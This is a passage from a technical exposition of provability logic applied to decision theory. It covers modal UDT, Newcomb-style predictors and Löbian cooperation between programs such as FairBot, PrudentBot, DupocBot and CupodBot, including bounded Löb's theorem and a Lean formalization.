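- If o is ¬a, the statement in the box is equivalent to ¬a, so a is again □⊥. Since this is false, o is true.

The agent brings about o in every case except the one where nothing could bring it about. Slepnev called this "logical causality" because the outcome depends on the action through proof rather than a physical process. Abram Demski objected in a comment that the name suggested a way of answering any mathematical "what if", such as what would follow if π were 3, whereas the method covers only suppositions about the agent's own actions.

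### From a program to a formula

So far the equations come from inspecting a program and writing down what it seems to do. Fallenstein spelled out what justifies this step:

1. Write the agent as a program that may ask a halting oracle whether PA proves certain sentences. The sentences may mention the program's own output, by quining.
2. Show in PA, from the source code, that the statement "A() returns 1" satisfies a fully modalized equation.
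3. Find a formula without variables that solves the equation in GL.
4. Conclude that PA proves "A() returns 1" equivalent to that formula.

The last step needs more than uniqueness within GL, because "A() returns 1" is a long arithmetical sentence about a particular program, while the solution from GL may be as short as ⊤. *A primer on provability logic* states the stronger theorem that any two arithmetical sentences are provably equivalent in PA if PA proves that they satisfy the same fully modalized equation. Two programmers can therefore write the agent in different languages and get the same behavior, as long as both programs satisfy the same equation.

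Agents with more options need more equations. With m actions and n outcomes, there are m statements about the agent and n about the world, and exactly one in each group is true. If a program's action depends only on which of the m × n conditionals are provable, there are finitely many cases. Two actions and four outcomes, for example, give 8 conditionals and 256 cases. Each case has a formula stating exactly which conditionals are provable. The formula for an action joins with "or" the formulas for all cases in which the program returns that action. This construction shows that a formula for each action always exists, though a shorter one is usually available.

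### Evaluating formulas by height

Solving equations by substitution gets tedious when there are many boxes. Filling in a table is easier, with rows numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. These numbers are called heights. Within a row, "and", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual. □p is true at a height exactly when p is true at all lower heights.

In Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, there is nothing below height 0, so □p is true there and p is false. At every height above 0, □p is false because p is false at height 0, so p is true. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same truth value as p at every height.

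No truth value for p satisfies the equation p ↔ ¬p in any row of the table, while either value satisfies p ↔ p. If every p on the right is inside a box, each row depends only on the rows below it, so there is exactly one way to complete the table.

This also explains how the agent avoids the regress. To fill in a row for A() and U(), one finds the action from the lower rows, then the outcome from the action. The world may use the action in the same row because the agent never uses the outcome in that row. If each needed the other's value in the same row, neither could be found first, just as neither simulation could finish first. The box prevents this by making every trip around the circle lead to a lower height, and the heights end at 0.

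The table is a special case of possible-worlds models, in which □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it. For GL, access must be transitive, and no chain of access may continue forever. *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2023) gives a computer-checked proof that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true throughout every finite model in which access is transitive and no world has access to itself. A formula without variables has the same truth value at all worlds of the same height, so a single column of heights is enough.

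Each height corresponds to a possibility that PA does not rule out. At height 0, □⊥ is true, so PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At height 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. A formula with n boxes in front of ⊥ is true only below height n, and PA+n has the negation of that formula as an axiom. So PA+n rules out the first n rows and proves a formula without variables exactly if the formula is true at height n and above. PA by itself proves only what is true in every row.

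None of the rows is the real situation, because each makes □ⁿ⊥ (⊥ preceded by n boxes) true for some n, while PA is sound, so □ⁿ⊥ is actually false. The real situation is the limit of the rows as height increases. Every boxed formula is true at height 0 and stays false above the first height where the formula inside the box is false. It therefore changes value at most once, so any formula without variables eventually settles on one value. Some PA+n proves the formula if that value is true and its negation if that value is false. Since PA+n is sound, the settled value is the formula's real truth value. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* cites George Boolos's textbook on provability logic for a proof that PA+n decides each such formula once n is large enough.

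If no box changes between one row of the table and the next, nothing changes afterwards, so a problem with k different boxes settles by height k. Formulas with free variables take much more computation, because one column is no longer enough and a procedure has to search through branching models. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but the problem is as hard as any other with that property. Most researchers expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case. Maggesi and Perini Brogi built a prover for GL that either proves a given formula or returns a model in which the formula fails. An agent in a fully specified world leads only to formulas without variables, so the short table is enough.

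### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome:

```
def A():
    for u in outcomes_from_best_to_worst:
        for a in actions:
            if provable("if A() returns a, then U() returns u"):
                return a
    return default_action
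```

In GL, the formula for an action is true when some conditional about that action is provable and no conditional earlier in the search is. The formula for the default action is also true when no conditional is provable. Every statement about the world appears inside the provability operator □.

The two bills make a good first exercise. Suppose the agent tries the 5-dollar bill before the 10-dollar bill. (The tables for modal UDT below are this reference's own hand calculations.)

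| Height | First provable conditional | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | taking 5 leads to 10 | takes 5 | 5 |
| 1 and above | taking 10 leads to 10 | takes 10 | 10 |

At height 0 everything is provable, so the agent acts on the first conditional it checks. This makes height 0 a counterexample to "taking 5 leads to 10", so that conditional is not provable at height 1 or above. The agent in fact takes the 10 dollars. PA can't prove this because it fails at height 0, but PA+1 can.

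The agent has no chicken rule. Slepnev remarked in the comments that the rule had disappeared and he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein suggested that the older agent had looked for only one payoff per action, so it could stop at a bad spurious one. Modal UDT tries the best outcome first, which serves the same purpose as the rule, as it did when Benson-Tilsen's lists began with the highest payoff.

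Spurious proofs can still exist, as Fallenstein pointed out. If the agent tries the 10-dollar bill first, it takes that bill at every height, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take the 5 dollars. PA then proves that taking the 5 dollars leads to 10. This does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, U() runs the agent to fill the closed box, and modal UDT gets the 1,000,000. Now let the predictor fill the box only if PA proves that the agent will take the closed box alone. If a means "A() takes one box", the closed box is full exactly if □a is true. The world's equations now contain the agent's action both inside a box and outside one:

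- 1,001,000 ↔ ¬a ∧ □a
- 1,000,000 ↔ a ∧ □a
- 1,000 ↔ ¬a ∧ ¬□a
- 0 ↔ a ∧ ¬□a

Suppose the agent tries taking one box before taking both. At each height, the closed box is full if the agent has taken one box at all lower heights.

| Height | First provable conditional | Action | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box leads to 1,001,000 | one box | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | both boxes lead to 1,001,000 | both boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
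| 2 | both boxes lead to 1,001,000 | both boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | one box leads to 1,000,000 | one box | empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | none | default action | empty | 0 or 1,000 |

At height 1, the agent takes one box in the only lower row, so that row can't contradict any conditional about taking both. The agent takes both and finds the closed box full. At height 2, the same conditional still holds in all lower rows, so the agent takes both again. But the predictor can no longer prove that the agent takes one box, because the agent took both at height 1. The closed box is therefore empty, which refutes the conditional for later rows. At height 3, the agent takes one box because that paid 1,000,000 at height 0, but it gets nothing. By height 4, each action has led to two different payoffs, so no conditional linking an action to a payoff holds in all lower rows.

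The real agent therefore takes its default action. If the default is to take one box, it gets 0, because the predictor needs a proof and there is none in PA. If the default is to take both boxes, it gets 1,000. The one-line program that always takes one box gets 1,000,000.

This agrees with what Fallenstein reported in February 2015. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had written a program to evaluate programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended it to run modal UDT as well. The extended program showed modal UDT taking its default action in this problem. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier derived a different answer on a whiteboard, and after seeing the program's result, they found a mistake in their proof.

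The order of the actions makes a difference. If the agent tries taking both boxes first, the table, again a hand calculation for this reference, is shorter:

| Height | First provable conditional | Action | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both boxes lead to 1,001,000 | both boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
| 1 | both boxes lead to 1,001,000 | both boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 2 | one box leads to 1,001,000 | one box | empty | 0 |
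| 3 and above | one box leads to 0 | one box | empty | 0 |

Here the agent takes one box and gets the worst payoff, because it has proved that taking one box leads to that payoff. Taking both boxes would have been better, but PA can't prove what the payoff would be. It is 1,001,000 at height 0 and 1,000 at height 1, and PA can't rule out either row.

Giving the agent a stronger theory doesn't recover the million. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 while the predictor still uses PA, the agent ignores row 0. If taking both boxes comes first in the order, the agent can then prove that doing so leads to 1,000, so it takes both. If taking one box comes first, the agent still ends up with its default action, one row later than before. In both cases the closed box is empty, because the predictor fills it only if the agent takes one box in every row.

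### When modal UDT finds the best action

Modal UDT does much better if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on what is provable about it. Fallenstein formalized this as a condition called provable extensionality. A decision problem meets it if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This always holds if every mention of the agent's action in the world's formulas is outside the boxes.

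Newcomb's problem with the proving predictor fails the condition. Suppose one agent's statement "I take one box" is equivalent to ⊤, and another's is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Both statements are true, so both agents take one box. But PA proves only the first, so the first agent gets 1,000,000 and the second gets 0.

In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence T such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with T as an extra axiom. GL needs no new box for this, since PA with the axiom T proves p exactly if PA proves T → p. The proof goes as follows:

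1. In an extensional problem, each action has one true outcome. Let T be the complete list of actions and their outcomes.
2. Let a be the first action in the agent's order that leads to the best of these outcomes. With T as an axiom, PA proves that a leads to it.
3. Suppose the agent found a provable conditional earlier in its search. It would act on it, and since all the axioms are true, it would get the outcome in that conditional.
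4. That outcome would be better than the best one, or an action before a would also lead to the best one. Both contradict the choice of a.

The list in T tells the agent everything it needs to know, which may make the theorem look trivial. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces the list with a much more general axiom. Every entry in the list is a formula without variables, so PA+n proves it when n is large enough. The agent then needs no information about the particular problem, only enough trust in the consistency of its own theory. The essay also shows that, on an extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory of the same kind if modal UDT's axioms suffice to prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets.

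The world where action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 pays −1, shows why a stronger theory can matter. Suppose the agent tries action 1 first and searches in PA:

| Height | First provable conditional | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 leads to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | action 2 leads to 10 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | action 1 leads to 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 and above | action 2 leads to −1 | 2 | −1 |

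The agent settles for −1, the only payoff it can prove. In PA+1 it ignores row 0, the only row where PA is inconsistent, so it can prove that action 1 leads to 10 and takes it. If action 2 comes first in the order, PA alone happens to be enough, because the agent never takes action 1 at height 0 and so nothing contradicts the conditional that action 1 leads to 10.

### Problems designed against one decision theory

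The theorem lets the required n depend on the problem, and this is unavoidable. A LessWrong forum user called drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein turned this into a theorem of provability logic shortly before publishing the optimality result.

In the "evil" problem for a given theory, the outcome depends on whether the agent takes the same action that the theory would take in this very problem. An agent that does so gets the second-best outcome, and any other agent gets the best. This description is circular, but because the theory's formulas are fully modalized, the fixed-point theorem determines what the theory would do, and that action is then a fixed part of the problem. The problem is extensional because it treats all agents that take the same action alike. The targeted theory always matches its own action, so it gets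 the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes the other action gets the best.

This doesn't contradict the optimality result, as an example with two actions shows. Modal UDT with proofs in PA, trying action 1 first, always gets the second-best outcome in its own evil problem. It takes action 1 at height 0 and action 2 at height 1, because each is the first action that no lower height rules out as leading to the best outcome. From height 2 on, it takes action 1 and accepts the second-best outcome. On the same problem, modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 2 from height 3 on and gets the best outcome. The PA+1 version has an evil problem of its own, which a still stronger version can solve, so no single version is best on every extensional problem.

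One reader objected that the evil problem doesn't show a flaw in the losing theory. The winning agent has to think longer than the losing one, and an agent that thinks longer might be expected to win. The losing agent would do equally well if someone told it what the winner decides. On this view, the problem is just slightly too hard for one particular agent. The objection is fair as far as wisdom is concerned, but accepting it means accepting that no fixed amount of proving power is enough for all problems.

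Choosing at random doesn't fully escape the construction either. Drnickbone's original version includes a problem with N options that rewards the option the targeted theory is least likely to choose. Whichever theory is targeted, it chooses that option with probability at most 1/N.

Another proposal, *escalating* modal UDT, uses a stronger theory PA+n for each successive search. Ordinary modal UDT uses the same theory for every conditional, so its later searches can't assume that the earlier ones used a consistent theory. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that escalation makes the agent harder to predict than one might expect, even for a theory much stronger than PA. It also shows that a program that always takes the same action can do better than the escalating agent in worlds that contain a predictor.

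Such worlds create an obstacle that no choice of theory removes. Herreshoff helped work out a pair of them. In the first world, the agent gets the good outcome exactly if PA proves that it takes action 1. The second world is the same, with action 2 in place of action 1. A program that always takes that world's action wins in either one alone, but no set of fully modalized formulas wins in both.

The reason is that at height 0 every boxed formula is true, whatever the world contains, so the agent's formulas give the same action in both worlds. To win, the agent must take action 1 at every height in the first world and action 2 at every height in the second, so it can't win in both. The agent knows the source code of the world it is in, but this knowledge doesn't affect its action at height 0, and a predictor that relies on PA can't rule that height out.

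## Two agents that prove things about each other

The predictors discussed so far had no payoffs of their own. When the second program is also a player, each program is part of the other's environment, and both have to work out what the other will do at the same time. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code. As before, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the programs simulate each other, they never finish. Agents that compare provable payoffs can fail to cooperate just because they check their actions in different orders.

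The informal case for cooperating predates these programs. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate. J. V. Howard, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, compared the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. A player who expects the other to reach the same decision is in effect choosing between a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and thought the players only needed to know that they have similar minds, a claim that is very controversial among decision theorists. Programs that can read each other don't need that assumption, because each can try to prove what the other will do.

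### Choosing a program instead of a move

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz treated the people who write the programs, rather than the programs, as the players. Each writer submits a program, the programs read each other's code, and the programs' moves determine the writers' payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs where neither writer could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

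Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs identical to itself, also form one. Each writer gets 2, and a writer who submitted any other program would get at most 1, because CliqueBot would defect against it. Cooperation is therefore stable even when the game is played only once and the players have no reputation to protect.

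But as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adding a comment to one of two CliqueBot copies is enough to make them defect against each other. CliqueBot could include a list of other programs to accept, but its programmer would have to work out which programs belong on it. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work this out itself.

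### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot cooperates exactly if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(FairBot) == 'C'"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Like Slepnev's agent, FairBot uses a halting oracle to check whether a proof exists and refers to its own text by quining. Since PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

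FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is harder to predict, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit the code. The first FairBot appears to need a proof that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. No finite proof could contain that chain, so one would expect both to find no proof and defect.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. If the two programs are identical, one application of Löb's theorem is enough to prove this, as it was for the program that returns 1 when it finds a proof that it returns 1. Barasz and colleagues also prove it for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

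1. The first program cooperates if PA proves B, and the second cooperates if PA proves A. PA can read this off the code, so it proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. PA therefore proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Any proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

PA thus proves A and proves B, so each FairBot learns that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

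Steps 1 to 4 establish only what would happen if a proof of mutual cooperation existed, and Löb's theorem then shows that one does. This argument doesn't need the endless chain "I prove that you prove that I prove" because it never follows either program's search. The proof of Löb's theorem instead uses a single sentence about its own provability.

The heights from provability logic show why the two FairBots cooperate. Suppose one of them defects at some height, and take the lowest height where this happens. The other FairBot cooperates at all lower heights, so its cooperation counts as provable at this height. But then the first FairBot cooperates here, which contradicts the assumption, so neither FairBot defects at any height.

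Two FairBots can cooperate while using different theories, as long as both theories include everything provable in some common theory that can carry out the five steps. For example, one FairBot could search for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA with the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, even though the two theories contradict each other.

Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, since no replacement program can defect against FairBot and get 3. FairBot prints C only if it has a proof that the other program prints C, and no such proof exists for a program that prints D. Critch uses this fact to answer the objection that a FairBot should defect at the last moment. In Critch's example, the two programs run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. What one computer prints has no physical effect on the other, so causal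 decision theory seems to recommend printing D and collecting 3. Critch answers that the proof requirement makes this outcome logically impossible.

### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. FairBot gets a payoff of 2, when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues think that if this seems decent, it is only because we imagine CooperateBot as a person. They describe someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect friends. The cold virus could have mutated into something much worse but didn't, so with suitable payoffs it plays the part of CooperateBot. Nobody thinks the patient should go out and spread the virus in return.

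Their PrudentBot therefore adds a second condition, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if (provable("opponent(PrudentBot) == 'C'")
            and provable_in_PA_plus_1("opponent(DefectBot) == 'D'")):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

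The second condition needs the stronger theory because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists, and PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent. From this axiom and DefectBot's code, PA+1 proves that PA never proves that DefectBot cooperates, and so that FairBot defects.

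A table of heights shows the difference. PA proves what holds at every height, while PA+1 may ignore height 0.

| Program and opponent | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against itself | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
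| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot with both checks in PA, against itself | cooperates | defects | defects |

At height 0 everything is provable, so even PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot there. Because of this exception, PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that used PA for both checks would therefore fail its own test and defect against its copies, as the last row shows. Using a theory stronger than PA+1 in the second check would do no harm and would let PrudentBot recognize more programs as worth cooperating with.

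### Ranks of modal agents

PrudentBot depends on a third program, DefectBot, and this kind of dependence could start a new regress. Suppose one agent checks how its opponent treats a second agent, which checks how its own opponents treat a third, and so on without end. Working out what the first agent does would then require settling an infinite series of imaginary games. Barasz and colleagues prevent this by letting each agent consult only simpler ones.

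The exact rule assigns each agent a rank. A *modal agent* of rank 0 chooses its action using a fully modalized formula that refers only to whether the opponent cooperates with it. The formula for a modal agent of rank k may also refer to whether the opponent cooperates with specific modal agents of rank below k. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula also refers to whether the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

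To work out a game between X and Y, we write an equation for each player. These equations may refer to games between X and the agents that Y consults, or between Y and the agents that X consults. Each of these games has a lower combined rank than the game it came from, so the list of games is finite. Within a game, the players' actions can depend on each other, but only inside boxes. The equations are therefore fully modalized, and by the fixed-point and uniqueness theorems they have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

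Modal agents therefore respond only to what their opponents provably do, not to their code. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats a copy of itself differently from a program that provably behaves the same but has different code.

Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that a rank-0 agent, which consults no third parties, cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent can only use what is provable about the opponent's cooperation. CooperateBot provably cooperates, and so does FairBot if PA proves that the agent cooperates with it. The agent therefore can't distinguish the two opponents and treats them alike. An agent that consults third parties can distinguish them by checking how they treat DefectBot.

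### A limit on the length of proofs

FairBot and PrudentBot need an oracle, which no real computer has. Critch therefore limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) called the limited program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and also studied its counterpart, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Later work uses the names DupocBot and CupodBot.

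```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if provable_within(k, "opponent(DupocBot) == 'C'"):
        return "C"
    return "D"

def CupodBot(opponent):
    if provable_within(k, "opponent(CupodBot) == 'D'"):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The limit k matters even in easy cases. If k is 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 characters. If k is a billion, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

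The worry about the endless chain now looks more serious, since a long chain would soon reach the limit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what this limited FairBot does against itself when k is very large. At first, none gave the right answer with a valid reason. In talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, Critch and colleagues found that about 95 percent expected the search to reach its limit without finding a proof and the program to defect.

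Another tempting approach is to reason backwards from smaller values of k, as one does with a game of many rounds. But there is only one round, and DupocBot with limit k asks only about opponents that face that same limit. The answer comes from a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. In its simplest form, Critch's result is:

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. If a theory proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k characters, then there is a number K such that the theory proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

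The theory must include enough arithmetic to describe programs, and it must write numbers in binary or some similar notation, so that k takes only about log k characters. A trillion, for example, takes 40 binary digits. It must also be able to check its own proofs without making them too much longer. For simplicity, assume that checking a proof takes a second proof longer by at most a constant factor. The argument then has four steps:

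1. Choose a smaller limit g(k), such as the square root of k. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L(k) that is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. The theory can combine that proof with a check of it to get a proof of p(k). When k is large, the result has fewer than k characters, because g(k) is so much smaller than k.
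3. By assumption, p(k) is true if it has a proof that short. So if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. But that is equivalent to L(k), so the theory has now proved L(k) for every large k.
4. The proof in step 3 treats k as a variable, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular k adds only about log k characters. When k is large, the total is less than g(k), so L(k) has a proof within the smaller limit, and p(k) follows.

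The fourth step shows why the proof fits within the limit. One general argument covers every large k, and its length barely grows as the limit rises. A chain of nested proofs would get longer with each added level.

If p(k) is the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with itself", DupocBot's code directly satisfies the theorem's assumption, so DupocBot cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough. By the same reasoning, CupodBot defects against itself, because finding a proof makes it defect. Only DupocBot achieves mutual cooperation with itself, even though CupodBot looks kinder because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

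Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs that have different code and different limits. Critch proves this for any two programs that each cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other cooperates, if both limits are large enough. Each program must also allow longer proofs against opponents with longer code. Otherwise a program with a small limit might not have room in its proofs to write down an opponent's enormous limit.

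Löb's theorem also affects programs that look for proofs of conditionals about their own actions. Critch and colleagues describe one, DIMCID, that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated as an easy exercise that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that it defects against every program when k, the limit on proof length, is large. If DIMCID provably defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, so the conditional is provable and DIMCID defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID provably defects. This is the same kind of spurious proof that made an earlier agent turn down 10 dollars, and limiting proof length does not prevent it.

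### DupocBot against CupodBot

Löb's theorem determines how DupocBot and CupodBot each act against a copy of themselves, but not how they act against each other. When they play each other, neither program's hypothesis about the other is self-fulfilling. For example, if DupocBot proves that CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates, but this doesn't make CupodBot cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and listed the question as an open problem.

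A symmetry argument almost proves that when CupodBot and DupocBot play each other, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. CupodBot is DupocBot with the letters C and D exchanged, so the two should make opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But the exchange applies only to the programs, not to the proof checker they both use, so a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection.

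Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two letters alike. It adds the letters to PA as new symbols, one for each move, with an axiom that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which. The axiom also appears in mirrored form, with the letters exchanged. Exchanging the letters throughout any proof keeps every step valid and leaves the number of symbols unchanged. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly if its mirrored form has one.

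A sentence about a program normally refers to it by a code number. Exchanging C and D in the sentence doesn't change that number, so the mirrored sentence would still be about the original program. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program and its mirror image the same number, and use the two new symbols to indicate which one is meant. Exchanging the symbols then exchanges the programs as well.

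The rest of the proof is short:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Each of these sentences is the mirror image of the other.
2. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true sentences.
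4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, not just large k. It answers the question for the symmetric system that Duclaux and colleagues built. Critch and colleagues had left their proof system unspecified, and the argument doesn't cover systems in which one move is easier to reason about than the other.

Duclaux and colleagues checked this result and the others in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. To their knowledge, nobody had formalized games between programs with limited proof searches before. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over two months. If the kernel accepts a proof, its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a reader still has to trust the kernel, the library of logic that the project builds on, and ten definitions of things like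 "program" and "proof length", which might not capture the intended concepts. About 96,000 of the lines prove one lemma, that the system can check its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The lemma only bounds it by a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because bounded Löb's theorem uses the lemma for proofs far shorter than k.

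### What it costs to certify a failed search

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols. The proof system can prove both by checking every possible proof up to length k and recording that none of them works, but that record is far longer than k.

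One might still suspect that a clever short proof usually exists. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that it can't always:

```
def AntiBot(opponent):
    if provable_within(k, "AntiBot(AntiBot) == 'D'"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If AntiBot's search found a proof of "AntiBot defects against itself", AntiBot would cooperate with itself, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, which makes the sentence true. But the sentence has no proof within the search limit of k symbols, because the search would have found it. A proof that a search has failed may therefore have to be longer than any proof the search examined.

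This affects any program whose opponent acts on a failed search. CupodTrollBot, for example, cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, and cooperates if it finds none. Against DupocBot the search fails, because DupocBot's code is not CupodBot's, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, fails. If that proof exists, both cooperate. If not, DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

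Nobody knows which of these happens, because the answer depends on an open problem in logic. If the system had a short proof of a contradiction, it would also have short proofs of everything else, including the sentence CupodTrollBot looks for. A proof that the search fails can therefore be extended by a few lines to show that no contradiction has a proof of up to about k symbols. The system can prove this limited form of its own consistency for any given length n, since only finitely many proofs are that short. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε, a bound much smaller than n when ε is small. As far as Duclaux and colleagues are aware, it is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough.

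They settle 69 of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs. For the other nine, they prove what would happen under each possible answer to the question of how long the relevant proofs are. The Lean code can't settle these cases because the necessary mathematics is missing.

The unlimited PrudentBot had the same difficulty, because it needed to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. It could use PA+1 for that check, but a program with limited searches can only raise its limit. Barasz and colleagues claimed in 2014 that all their agents have limited versions and that their theorems still hold with suitable limits. Critch and colleagues were less sure and listed a limited PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues define one that uses the limit k for both checks. This version exists and, like the original, defects against CooperateBot. But whether it cooperates with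 DupocBot, or even with itself, also depends on proofs of failed searches.

Self-fulfilling cooperation avoids the problem because it depends on proof searches that succeed. When DupocBot meets its copy, bounded Löb's theorem shows that a proof of cooperation exists within the limit.

### Objections

People and organizations almost never exchange source code, and Barasz and colleagues regard the perfectly reliable exchange of code as the most artificial part of their setup. They think people's ability to read each other resembles such an exchange only very slightly, and that governments and companies may come closer. They say their theorems don't yet show that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

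Critch and colleagues are more optimistic, because companies can read each other's bylaws and programs can often read other programs. They add that the Nash equilibrium has a similar problem, since it requires players to have accurate expectations about each other, usually without an explanation of where these come from. If players can gain that knowledge through discussion or inspection, they could also reveal commitments such as "we cooperate once we know that you will" in the same way. This is a fair point against anyone who accepts Nash equilibria in single games without question. But bylaws leave much more to judgment than code does, and DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof. Each side would also need to know that the other will follow the rules it has read.

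Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that tolerates some uncertainty about its opponent. It cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When two copies meet and k is large, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9. The proof must still be certain, even though it is about a probability.

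A second objection is that going through every string takes far too long, as it did for Slepnev's first agent. Critch and colleagues reply that bounded Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. A practical version would have to find such proofs for opponents it had not seen before, perhaps with methods from existing proof software. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots of this kind could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem. Changing the search order helps only when a proof exists, so against DefectBot, DupocBot as written still has to go through every string up to its limit before it defects.

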